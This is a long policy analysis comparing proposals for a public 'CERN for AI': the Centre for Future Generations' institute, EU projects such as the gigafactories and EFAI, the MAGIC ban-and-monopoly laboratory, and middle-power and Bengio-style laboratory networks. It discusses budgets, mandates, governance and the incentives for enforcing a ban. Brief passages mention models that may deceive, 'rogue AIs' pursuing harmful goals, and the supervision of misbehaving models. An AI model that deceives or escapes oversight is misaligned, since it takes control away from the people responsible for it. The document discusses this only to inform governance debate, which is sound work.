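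The EU, its member countries and companies would pay most of the cost upfront. Income from licence fees and renting out spare computers would come later. Hoos and Irgens stress that CERN accepts only public money, to protect its decisions from private interests. Juijn and colleagues see this danger too, and warn that some companies may try to sacrifice trustworthiness for speed. They want the institute's leadership to set up guardrails against this, but the leadership would also have to keep those companies funding the institute.

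A budget designed to match competitors goes out of date as they spend more. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that, by May 2026, forecasters expected the four largest American cloud companies to invest $665 billion that year. AI chips also last only about four years, so the institute would need to replace them before its first programmes had finished. The Centre for Future Generations accepts that the initial sum cannot sustain the institute indefinitely.

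The 2024 report argues that a cheaper institute would be a worse investment, because the best product takes most of the market. That may be right, but the report's curve of returns rising with size uses values invented for illustration.

The Centre for Future Generations recommends setting up the institute as a Joint Undertaking, a research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Centre commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare the legal models of six institutions, including CERN. A Joint Undertaking can take public and private money, sell products, set its own salaries and admit countries outside the EU. It is also quick to set up. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. Hiring went less well, and EuroHPC still had only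 36 staff in 2023, whereas the budget for the new institute assumes 3,000 people for all three years.

### Whether "trustworthy" sets a limit

The Centre for Future Generations derived the whole design from two requirements. The institute must eventually be able to "responsibly push the envelope of AI capabilities", and it must improve Europe's competitiveness and security from the first day. The two goals compete for money, because basic research takes a long time to produce results and ministers want them early. But a more capable model would help with both, so the word "trustworthy" is the only part of the mission that could keep the institute from building one.

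The word could mean that the institute must show that a system will be reliable before building it. The scaling programmes give this reading some support, because they exist to scale up methods that make AI more trustworthy, and a team without such a method should have nothing to scale up.

Juijn and colleagues set no test that a model must pass before training. Following EU ethics guidelines, they define AI as trustworthy if a diverse group of people shapes it, it is safe, robust and secure, and its provider is accountable. A model of any capability could in principle meet these conditions.

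The blueprint also treats trust as a selling point. It cites a Deloitte survey in which organisations that trusted AI were more likely to adopt it, by 26% in the blueprint's printed version and 24% in its web version. Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* calls truly trustworthy AI the overarching goal but also promises the EU "a multi-trillion euro market share". So "trustworthy" mainly describes the product. The institute would fulfil its mission by building a reliable model that outperformed all others, and would then have every reason to start on a better one.

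### Whether safety research needs frontier models

The plan is easier to defend if learning to make advanced AI safe requires building it. Juijn and colleagues give three reasons why research on trustworthy AI needs so much compute. Models of many designs improve with size and data, so whichever approach succeeds will need a lot of compute to become competitive. Good researchers go where the compute is. An institute that tests several approaches at once needs more compute than one that tests them in turn. They add that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seems to need a lot of compute to advance much further.

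AI companies argue more strongly that safety research needs frontier systems. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that this is largely why it exists, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. On this view, behaviour such as deception may appear only in very capable models, and some safety techniques may work only on them.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* (2026) tests this claim against 521 papers and posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025. A language model rated how far the main result of each depended on frontier models. Of the 477 it could rate, only 13, or 2.7%, needed them. Stronger models helped with another third, and the rest used weaker models or none. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% needed frontier models. In interpretability, which comes first on the institute's list of foundational topics, 86.5%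 of the work used weaker models or none. Work on supervising models that might misbehave needed frontier models most often, in 8.9% of cases.

The figures probably understate the need. Most researchers have no access to unreleased models, so experiments that require them are rarely published, and dangers that first arise in much stronger systems have not yet produced any papers. Still, the figures are evidence against buying a frontier-sized cluster at the outset for safety. A public institute could also study the companies' models instead of building its own, if the companies gave it access. Recruitment and parallel experiments justify a large computer, but the institute would need to match the companies' computing power only if it wanted to sell a competing model.

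A safety method also helps only if other developers use it. Juijn and colleagues hope that a higher European standard of transparency would put competitors under economic pressure to match it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement than from a lack of research, so economic pressure would not be enough to answer its criticism.

### Second thoughts about the frontier

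Garicano and Saa-Requejo responded to the blueprint in May 2026 with a cheaper proposal. They argue that customers can switch between AI models almost freely, so competition will keep prices low and the profits will go to chipmakers and to the organisations that learn to use AI well. They therefore propose that middle powers pay for a shared open-weight model one or two tiers behind the best, as insurance in case the leading companies ration access or one of them monopolises the market. This would remove much of the pressure to hurry, but the shared model would still have to improve whenever the leading models did.

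One of the plan's co-authors commented under the article that they had "definitely moved away from" a public effort to compete directly at the frontier. The co-author still wanted Europe to build more compute, but doubted strategies that rely on open models because independent tests suggested that Chinese open models were falling further behind.

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* still recommends a CERN for AI, but as a long-term measure, to train "sovereign models", do safety research and partner with other countries. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre welcomed a separate plan by France, Germany and the Commission and asked them for a more specific mission. The team has since moved to Arq, a new foundation led by co-author Max Reddel, according to the Centre's *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*.

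### The mandate questions

The institute must deliver science and useful applications, but it doesn't have to achieve any particular result. Its programmes have more specific mandates, because each director must agree on measures of success and checkpoints before the work starts.

The institute as a whole has no end point, although every programme within it does. The Centre for Future Generations compares the institute to a greenhouse in which European technology can grow until it thrives on its own. That could have served as an end condition if the Centre had said how to tell when it was met.

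The plan does not rule out any capability. Juijn and colleagues even list intelligence gathering among the possible defensive projects, and neither report contains anything like CERN's ban on military work.

Participation would depend on trust and money. The founders would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to upper-tier work. Partial members would pay less and have access only to low-security research and to products that run on the institute's servers. Outside universities and companies could join some programmes under strict security rules.

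The institute's leaders could change its strategy only with a supermajority of all full members and another of the founding countries, so newer members could not outvote the founders. The Mission Alignment Board would write a Responsible Governance Plan specifying in advance which events should trigger stricter oversight. In one passage, Petropoulos and colleagues require both the member countries and the executive director to approve this plan, which would let the director veto stricter oversight of the director's own work.

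A Joint Undertaking is based on an EU regulation, which the EU's governments could amend without the consent of Britain, Switzerland or Canada. Those countries would not have the veto that CERN's members have.

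## What the European Union has built so far

Since Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea of a CERN for AI in July 2024, the European Union has started a science programme, a contest, a set of very large data centres and, in December 2026, a research laboratory. Together they could cost about as much as the Centre for Future Generations' €30 to 35 billion plan. But nearly all of the money would go to the data centres, whose users would decide what to work on.

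### A science programme, a contest and seven data centres

RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is a virtual institute with no campus. It pools computing time, data, grants and people from existing institutions. The Commission began a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from the EU's research fund. Its tasks are to help scientists in other fields use AI and to support basic research on AI itself. Its grants end, but the institute could go on for as long as scientists use AI. RAISE is small compared with the institute in the Centre's plan, which would spend €107 million in about four days.

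The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the Commission opened in February 2026, has a much clearer end point. One winner gets time on Europe's public supercomputers to train a very large model, and the contest's goal is met once that model exists. This makes the contest cheap to run and easy to stop. Its weakness is that it aims for size, which is a poor measure of usefulness. If the winning model is a year behind the companies' models when training ends, few people may use it, and the prize does not cover a successor.

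The largest item by far is the AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In February 2025, von der Leyen launched InvestAI, the Commission's drive to raise money for AI, and called the gigafactories a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" (Process Excellence Network, *EU launches InvestAI & AI Champions initiatives*). The EU invited bids for seven of them in July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). It hopes to attract up to €30 billion of investment (EconoTimes, *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need*, 2026).

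The €30 billion budget looks tight for seven sites of 100,000 chips each. It comes to about €43,000 per chip, which has to cover the chip, its share of the network, the building and the power equipment. The Centre's 2024 budget allowed about €61,000 per chip for the same things, counting the two processors in each of its superchips as separate chips. The operators will need cheaper chips, smaller sites or more money.

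A gigafactory supplies computing for others to use and has no research mission of its own, so the questions about mandates hardly apply to it.

### Why the sites are spread out, and the complaint about it

Von der Leyen justified this design by saying that the gigafactories would let "all our scientists and companies – not just the biggest" develop very large models. A network of data centres can serve a start-up in one country and a hospital in another on the same day, whereas an institute with its own staff serves its own programmes first.

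Spreading the chips across several sites also makes them easier to power. At the power consumption assumed in the Centre's budget, 700,000 chips on one site would need more than 800 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Having several sites also lets several governments open a data centre, which makes them more likely to vote for the budget.

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens complain that the Commission's projects do not resemble CERN. This is certainly true of the gigafactories, which have no treaty, rely partly on private money and are spread over seven sites. The lack of a single site seems the most serious difference, because researchers who log in to a distant data centre get the computing but never meet its other users.

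A distributed network of seven sites with different operators is well suited to training a hundred medium-sized models for biology, materials or weather. It is a poor tool for catching up with the American companies, because training one enormous model works best on chips that sit close together under one management. Von der Leyen nevertheless presented the network as a way to develop "the most advanced very large models".

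Hoos was also one of five researchers who commented in October 2026 on a deal between the German government and the American chipmaker Nvidia to bring more chips to Germany. *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) opens with a summary that describes the deal as sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software, and says Europe's best chance of catching up lies in specific applications. This is a competitive argument for narrow missions, separate from any safety argument.

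### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the closest thing the EU has to an actual laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026. It probably grew out of the earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission, which the Centre for Future Generations had asked them to make more specific.

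The Élysée's official statement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit research laboratory. Its founders want it to take on projects that pay off too slowly for venture capital and need too much computing and engineering for a university. This is close to the gap that Gary Marcus identified in 2017. One section is headed "Beyond Large Language Models", which suggests that the founders, like the Centre, would rather look for new approaches than copy the American companies. They also hope the laboratory will keep talented researchers in Europe and lead to new companies.

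The founders put the starting budget at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl, have committed €800 million over five years. At least €200 million must come from elsewhere, presumably from public budgets. The participating countries are also "planning" to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on public computers for five years, but they have not yet committed to this. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

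The €800 million in private money comes to €160 million a year over five years. If EFAI spent all of that on staff, at the Centre's assumed €500,000 per person, it could employ 320 people, compared with 3,000 in the Centre's plan. At the rate forecasters expected for 2026, the four largest American cloud companies would together invest €800 million in about half a day.

EFAI would need about 11,400 chips running nonstop for a year to reach 100 million GPU-hours. In practice chips are sometimes idle, and at 80% use EFAI would need about 14,300.

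| | AI chips | Compared with EFAI |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI, as planned | 11,400 running all year | |
| One gigafactory | 100,000 | 9 times as many |
| The Centre for Future Generations' plan | 400,000 (in 200,000 superchips) | 35 times as many |
| Seven gigafactories | 700,000 | 61 times as many |

The number of chips is only a rough guide to computing power, because a new chip may do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and such chips typically reach about 40% of their maximum in training. At that rate, 100 million hours on H100s would yield 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly ten times what it took to train GPT-4 and more than a thousand times what it took to train AlphaFold 2.

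EFAI could thus train a model well beyond GPT-4, which came out in 2023, if it gave that one model a whole year's computing. No research laboratory could sensibly do this, since most of its computing has to go on experiments, including the many that fail. The planned computing is therefore far too little for an AI race, but it would be plenty for a laboratory with a set list of scientific problems of AlphaFold's size.

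The computing time may also be the most valuable part of the deal. If a GPU-hour cost €2 to rent, a price chosen only for illustration, the seven countries would be contributing the equivalent of €200 million a year, more than all the private partners together. Governments contributing that much could ask for considerable say over what the laboratory does.

### Science, independence or winning

Accounts of the laboratory's purpose differ. The official statement stresses open science and new approaches. Telecompaper describes a joint laboratory for frontier models that will reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* mentions it in a single sentence, as a collaboration to foster start-ups. Each description has some basis, because European leaders have alternated between several aims.

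In her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2026, von der Leyen said that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift from 2025, when European AI had been "essential to Europe's future independence". In the 2026 speech she also called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced talks with American laboratories about risks.

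By November her emphasis had changed again. After a summit in Dublin, she said that Europe needed €500 billion for computing power and its own frontier models, among other things, according to trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). The money would come from private investors and the EU's next long-term budget. EconoTimes gives the sum as a minimum for computing capacity and notes that it is a stated need on which nothing has been decided. The sum is about 17 times the target for the gigafactories and two and a half times the €200 billion that InvestAI is meant to raise. The request is hard to reconcile with the September speech, because Europe would have no reason to pay for its own frontier models if it were content to use those built by others.

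On 30 November, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave Europe about 12 to 18 months to create momentum. He set this deadline in a "blueprint" for von der Leyen, which was shorter than the report he had been due to deliver in March 2027. He submitted it instead of the report because he decided that AI was moving too fast to wait.

In B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), Snabe says he wants Europe to lead in the responsible development and use of industrial AI, where it creates the most value for society. He considers Europe far behind in developing AI but thinks it can still gain a great deal from using it. This is a narrower goal than the headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) suggests, which is to draw level by that deadline.

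One of his recommendations does put Europe in a race. He wants its share of the world's AI computing power to rise from less than 5% to 15% by 2030. How much Europe must build to reach that share depends on how much the rest of the world builds. If the world total only doubled each year from 2026 to 2030, it would grow 16-fold, and Europe's computing power would have to grow at least 48-fold to reach 15%. Because the target has a date, an outsider could check whether Europe has met it.

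Emmanuel Macron was blunter at the close of the Paris conference where EFAI was launched, saying, "We can win this race and we want to win this race." He was announcing industrial projects by eight companies, including Airbus, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, not describing the laboratory. Many of those projects have specific aims, such as low-emission aircraft, chip design centres and software that simulates vehicle safety. Even so, his public commitment to winning puts pressure on the ministers who will negotiate EFAI's rules.

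At the same conference, von der Leyen gave a more modest reason for spending. She argued that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, so Europe should invest where it was most at risk of dependency. This is a practical worry, since two leading American models went offline for 18 days in June.

Independence is a better goal for a project with a limited mandate than winning the AI race, because it can be completed. The project would succeed if European hospitals, companies and ministries could keep working with European models after a foreign government cut off their access to foreign ones, regardless of who was ahead. But it is hard to decide how good the European models must be. If users will accept only models as good as the best American one, the project will still have to keep up with the leader.

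The founders' choice of open science also conflicts with the goal of catching up. If EFAI found a better way to build AI and published it, American and Chinese companies could read the paper the same day and, with many times the computing power, would probably be first to build a large model with the new method. This would be a success for science, and perhaps for safety too, if the method made AI easier to control. But someone who had paid for EFAI in order to win would see it as helping competitors, and would press for secrecy the next time.

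### Whether EFAI is closer to CERN

EFAI partly addresses Hoos and Irgens's complaint, since it is planned as a dedicated laboratory with its own researchers. It still does not meet most of CAIRNE's other criteria.

EFAI's founders have chosen to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) rather than by treaty. The EU created this legal form in 2022 for digital projects shared by at least three member countries. The Commission must approve each consortium, and has promised to speed this up for EFAI. Setting up an EDIC is much faster than ratifying a treaty, but an EDIC is also easier to undo.

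Private partners supply most of the announced money, whereas CAIRNE insists on public funds and independence from industry. AMD's involvement is a little awkward for a project about European sovereignty, and a chipmaker has an interest in which chips the laboratory buys. EFAI's entire initial funding would cover only about one year of CERN's annual spending of more than a billion Swiss francs.

EFAI's founders hope to "anchor" talent in Europe, whereas CERN's visiting scientists go home. The word "anchor" suggests they are thinking of researchers who would otherwise leave for California.

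### The mandate questions

EFAI is meant to produce breakthroughs and start-ups that build on them. Its founders want new approaches beyond language models, but they have not set a particular result as the goal, such as a model that can prove its own reliability or a tool for designing vaccines. CERN does not promise particular discoveries either, but "AI beyond language models" is a far wider field than high-energy physics.

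The initial funding lasts five years. The founders call this the "first iteration", so they clearly expect more to follow. An EDIC's statutes must specify how long it will last and how its members can wind it up, so the seven countries will have to set an end date, though it could be a distant one. A stronger limit would be a review after five years, with renewal only if outside scientists judged that the laboratory had produced something companies would not have.

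The founders have announced two restrictions on EFAI, both concerning its form. As a non-profit, it cannot pay profits to shareholders, and as an open laboratory, it should publish its work. Neither stops it from training the most capable model it can, or from working on cyberattacks to study defence. Openness makes the lack of research limits more serious, because EFAI could not take back the weights of a dangerous model once it had published them. If the founders want to exclude military work or hold back certain models, the statutes are the right place to set those limits.

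The seven founding countries take part first, and other EU members may join an EDIC later on fair terms. Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which the Centre wanted as founders of its institute, are not among the seven. Open science should make the results available to everyone, including people outside Europe. But start-ups usually need something their competitors lack, and private partners who have put in €800 million may expect to see results early. The laboratory's openness will depend on the rules about who can see unpublished work.

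An assembly of the consortium's members, which also appoints the director, will have most of the control over the mandate. The Commission attends without a vote but can veto decisions about work funded by the EU programmes it manages. EFAI has an advisory committee whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Scientific advisers can warn that a laboratory is drifting from its purpose, but they cannot stop it. Unless EFAI's statutes are as hard to change as CERN's convention, a few governments that decide to join the race could turn an open research laboratory into a competitor. They might not even need to amend its present mandate, because it is so broad.

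## International laboratories for advanced AI: MAGIC and the middle-power blueprint

The seven countries behind EFAI can set any limits in its statutes, but those limits would not bind rivals such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Two proposals for larger international laboratories treat such rivals differently. Under the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), governments would ban advanced AI development everywhere except in one shared laboratory. Under a plan that 29 researchers published in November 2025, middle powers would pool their chips, money and talent to build frontier models, and others would remain free to build their own.

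### One laboratory and a ban on all others

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue that testing a finished AI system could come too late, because it may gain dangerous abilities during training. Governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to build them, and they want the same for advanced AI. They argue that someone must monitor each large training run and be able to stop it, which they think requires all such runs to happen in a single laboratory. They want this laboratory to be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

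MAGIC would be exclusive because nobody outside it could train a model with more than a set number of operations. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴, which was low even in 2023, at less than a tenth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger runs. This would need little new monitoring at home, because the companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. Members would also check that others were enforcing the ban. In the longer run, they would keep a register of advanced chips and deny chips, designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to sign or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay legal.

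Because MAGIC would focus on safety, its researchers would start by trying to match existing models with a design they could prove safe. If that worked, they would build something slightly more capable; otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough, however long it took. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there was little evidence for safer designs when they wrote, and that such designs would probably be less capable than ordinary ones for the same compute.

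Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, with its computers cut off from the internet. Scientists would know only their own part of the work, accept monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison for leaks. MAGIC would vet even its safety research before sharing it with member states. For example, if its staff found a way to get the same ability out of a smaller, more understandable model, someone else could apply that method to the largest models and make them far more powerful.

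MAGIC would be collective in that any country could join and share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific discoveries from narrow systems like AlphaFold, perhaps including a cure for cancer. A discovery costs almost nothing to copy, so every member could have it. Sharing would get harder if MAGIC later built general-purpose systems that automated much of the economy, because members would have to divide the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues want an equitable division but offer no formula. They also accept that many countries would observe the ban while only a few took part in the most sensitive research.

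### The Island and Brundage's coalition

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, described a similar arrangement in the Financial Times in April 2023. He imagined an "Island", an isolated and highly secure facility where researchers would work on what he called God-like AI while governments outlawed building it anywhere else. Systems could leave the Island only after its researchers had proved them safe. The Island was a thought experiment within a broader appeal, which Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarises as a call for AI companies to collaborate, invest more in safety and accept some government oversight.

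Brundage, who came to doubt the phrase "CERN for AI" through trying to design one, wants a single leading civilian project but would not begin with a ban. A coalition of companies and countries would first develop chips and data centres that even the best state hackers could not steal from. It would then pool its safety research and agree on how much risk to accept. The coalition would jointly build AI well beyond human intelligence only after these steps, and would then distribute weaker versions around the world.

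The coalition would grow in small steps. One company might contribute 1% of its compute, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign promises that take effect only when enough others have signed. This deals sensibly with the fear of moving first, since nobody has to give up a large advantage at once. But the project could slow down for safety only while it was well ahead, and Brundage concedes that the strength of outsiders would limit how long it could wait.

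### Why the ban matters so much

MAGIC can wait years for a proof of safety because a ban prevents anyone else from overtaking it. Without the ban, it would be a slow competitor with unusually strict rules, which its members would soon want to relax.

A simple example with two states shows how strong the ban has to be. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better. If both states join MAGIC and obey the ban, each gets 6. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend heavily and take risks without either gaining a lead. If one races while the other obeys the ban, the racer gets 8 and the other gets 0.

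Without enforcement, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, getting 8 instead of 6 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer 6.

If both states have signed, a state that wants to race has to do it secretly. Inspectors discover a secret project with probability p, and the other members then shut it down and cut off the cheat's supply of chips, which leaves the cheat with a payoff of 1. If the rival keeps the ban, cheating is worth 8(1 − p) + p, or 8 − 7p, on average. Keeping the ban is worth 6, so it is the better choice if p is above 2/7, or about 29%.

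Inspectors must be better to keep a state honest if it expects its rival to cheat. If the state stays honest, it gets 6 when they catch the rival and 0 when they don't, an average of 6p. If it cheats too, it gets 2 when the inspectors miss both projects, 8 when they catch only the rival's, and 1 whenever they catch its own. Assuming the chances of catching each project are independent, that averages 2 + 5p − 6p². Staying honest gives the higher average only if p is above 50%.

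| Chance of detection | Rival honest: keep the ban | Rival honest: cheat | Rival cheats: keep the ban | Rival cheats: cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 40% | 6 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

At 40%, with inspectors of the same quality, two states will both keep the ban if they trust each other and both cheat if they don't. At 60%, each state does best to comply whatever it believes about the other.

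The result also depends on how much states expect to gain. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects, the payoff from racing alone may be closer to 50 than to 8, and inspectors would have to catch about 90% of secret projects. If the payoff is 8 but a state caught cheating still ends up with 5, inspectors need to catch 67% of secret projects to deter it, even when its rival is honest. A great power that the others dare not punish might keep the full 6, and then even perfect detection would give it no reason to comply.

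Fear of the technology makes cheating less attractive. A government that thinks a secret project has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster worth 0 would value cheating on an honest rival at 5.6. That is less than the value of keeping the ban, so it would comply even without inspectors. This is the strongest point in MAGIC's favour, because MAGIC was proposed to prevent such a disaster. Persuading governments of the danger could therefore reduce the need for inspections, though a government that expected its rival to cheat might still race.

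### Inspectors, thieves and reluctant founders

Inspectors would have trouble enforcing the proposed limit. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and each of the EU's planned gigafactories would have 100,000 chips. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that chips are physical objects and easier to track than ideas. They cite an estimate that perhaps 30 organisations could assemble enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. But their limit was well below the state of the art, so many more organisations could have broken it.

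They would also lower the limit as training became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, the limit would have to be 32 times lower after five years, and about 30 H100s could then reach it in a month. Inspectors cannot watch every room with 30 chips, so the ban would work only temporarily.

A laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI would have enormous power. Hausenloy and colleagues rely on open membership to check that power, but they propose no voting rules. Brundage has a better answer, which is to keep the technology in one place but spread out the decisions. The riskiest steps would need approval from more of the parties, and the public would have a say in the rules for the AI's behaviour. People chosen by lot might make some decisions, since a country with its own secret project could otherwise use its vote to slow everyone else down. Forethought's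 *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* attributes most of the benefit to a monopoly on AGI and safeguards that stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Without those safeguards, a monopoly could be worse than the race to build AGI.

A single successful theft would expose the project's secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that large projects can keep secrets, since the United States hid its purpose while about 130,000 people worked on it. The public did not know the purpose, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) more cautiously recommends preparing plans for stolen model weights and for attempts by insiders to seize power. Forethought also proposes making sure that countries outside the project benefit from it,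 so that they have less reason to steal or race.

The hardest objection is that the United States or China might refuse to join. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, but suggest that the United States and a few other countries, where most advanced development happens, could begin with national bans and later turn them into a treaty. The events of June 2026 showed that the US government can take its companies' best models offline. Keeping them offline while Chinese companies carried on would be much harder.

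In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Brundage admits that his own plan is similar and might fail in the same way. He sees two differences that could help: AI began in companies rather than armies, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes a machine essential to producing advanced chips. The second advantage will shrink as China builds up its own supply chain.

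Some researchers still hope to slow AI development by agreement. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit foundation, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### A partnership without a ban

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) assumes that the AI race will continue and examines how countries outside it can cope. It argues that a country that relies on American or Chinese models can lose access to them, while one that avoids them falls behind in science, industry and defence.

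The warning about access soon looked justified. Washington cut off foreign users in June 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended Mythos, one of the affected models, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries (Winter-Levy 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers, which they call "bridge powers", to build frontier models together. Their economic reason is that training a model costs the same however many people use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion article, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training and each run their own copies of the model.

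The memo does not name the members. It adapts its comparison of national strategies from *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), which names some: Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, France and Britain. *Airbus for AI* advises starting with four laboratories rather than twenty, because a large consortium would struggle to act together.

The partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than it had members, so that enough talented people worked together. Countries could contribute money, computing power, data or staff. Members might have equal licensing rights or rights based on their contributions. The founders would decide whether to publish the models. Member states would oversee the leadership but leave it free to act quickly. Research would range from many small experiments to a few very large models.

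Abecassis and colleagues give no total budget, but they do project the cost of keeping up from past trends:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Ten countries could afford to split the cost of the 2028 cluster, at about $2 billion each. But a leading developer may carry out several such projects a year, and at the same rates of growth, a leading training run would cost about $38 billion in 2030 and a cluster about $74 billion.

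The memo sets no dated stages. The partnership could start on rented computers but would move to its own as soon as possible, because a foreign owner could cut off its access or tamper with its work. Tan and colleagues set out clearer steps for their similar plan. Each country would first choose a company or public laboratory to represent it. These would then form a joint enterprise to train the base models and sell them under a shared brand. Finally, each national partner would adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres. In its early years, the enterprise would build demand for existing open models and develop its own $2 billion model later. This is a sensible precaution because many publicly funded models have found few users.

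### A race run from further back

Some of the partnership's aims could fit a bounded mission. Abecassis and colleagues want guaranteed access, models reliable enough for sensitive government work, and democratic control. They say the partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful. Its researchers could look for new methods instead of copying the companies' approach on a larger scale.

But Abecassis and colleagues also want the partnership to "reach and then track or even surpass the AI frontier". They write that only models competitive with the best would protect members from dependency and weakness. By that standard, the partnership could never finish its work, because every new American model would put its members at risk again.

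It would also start far behind in computing power. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, while the United States had 1,079,000, almost 14 times as many. Abecassis and colleagues count on clever design to narrow the gap, as DeepSeek and Mistral did by coming close to the leading models at lower cost. They also count on talent. Of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the talent available to the middle powers, because it includes people who left them long ago and may not want to return.

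Abecassis and colleagues argue against simply following the leaders because AI tends towards monopoly, so followers will earn less and fall further behind. If so, a partnership with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power is also in serious trouble. If they are wrong, members could wait for good open models and save most of the money.

Airbus shows that latecomers can sometimes succeed. France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, combined their aircraft industries to challenge the Americans, with Britain making wings and Spain tail sections. But an AI model may be out of date within a year, whereas an airline can fly the same aircraft for 20 years. Airbus is also a company that must keep selling aircraft, so it is a poor template for a project that is meant to end.

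The partnership would depend on the United States, the country it is meant to insure against. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that training frontier models in practice requires American chips. Winter-Levy describes a "chokepoint world", in which AI advances quickly and the best models are far ahead of cheap alternatives. Middle powers would most need their own model in that world, and Washington would have the strongest reasons to restrict advanced technology. Winter-Levy thinks the best option for some countries may be a position in the supply chain that the Americans cannot do without.

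Middle powers could also pool resources in more modest ways. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends concentrating on regulated fields such as health care, transport and critical infrastructure, where reliability matters more than price. A partnership could specify tasks in those fields and test whether it had completed them. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* suggests that middle powers could serve as independent evaluators and neutral inspectors of agreements. MAGIC would need such inspectors, and the United States and China might trust inspectors from Singapore or Switzerland more than each other's.

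### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI and one of the memo's 29 authors, had proposed something between the two designs. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), he called for a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly with public money. Their single mission would be to defend humanity against "rogue AIs", meaning systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. Their rules would forbid using AI to gain military or economic dominance.

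Bengio prefers several laboratories so that if one lost control of a system, or its country became a dictatorship, the others would have AI of similar strength. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them and set safety standards. The laboratories would share advances with one another but keep many of them from the public, so that attackers could not study the defences. They would release safe, useful by-products more widely, for instance in medicine. Having several laboratories is a good answer to the danger of a monopoly, but it would give thieves more places to steal the technology from.

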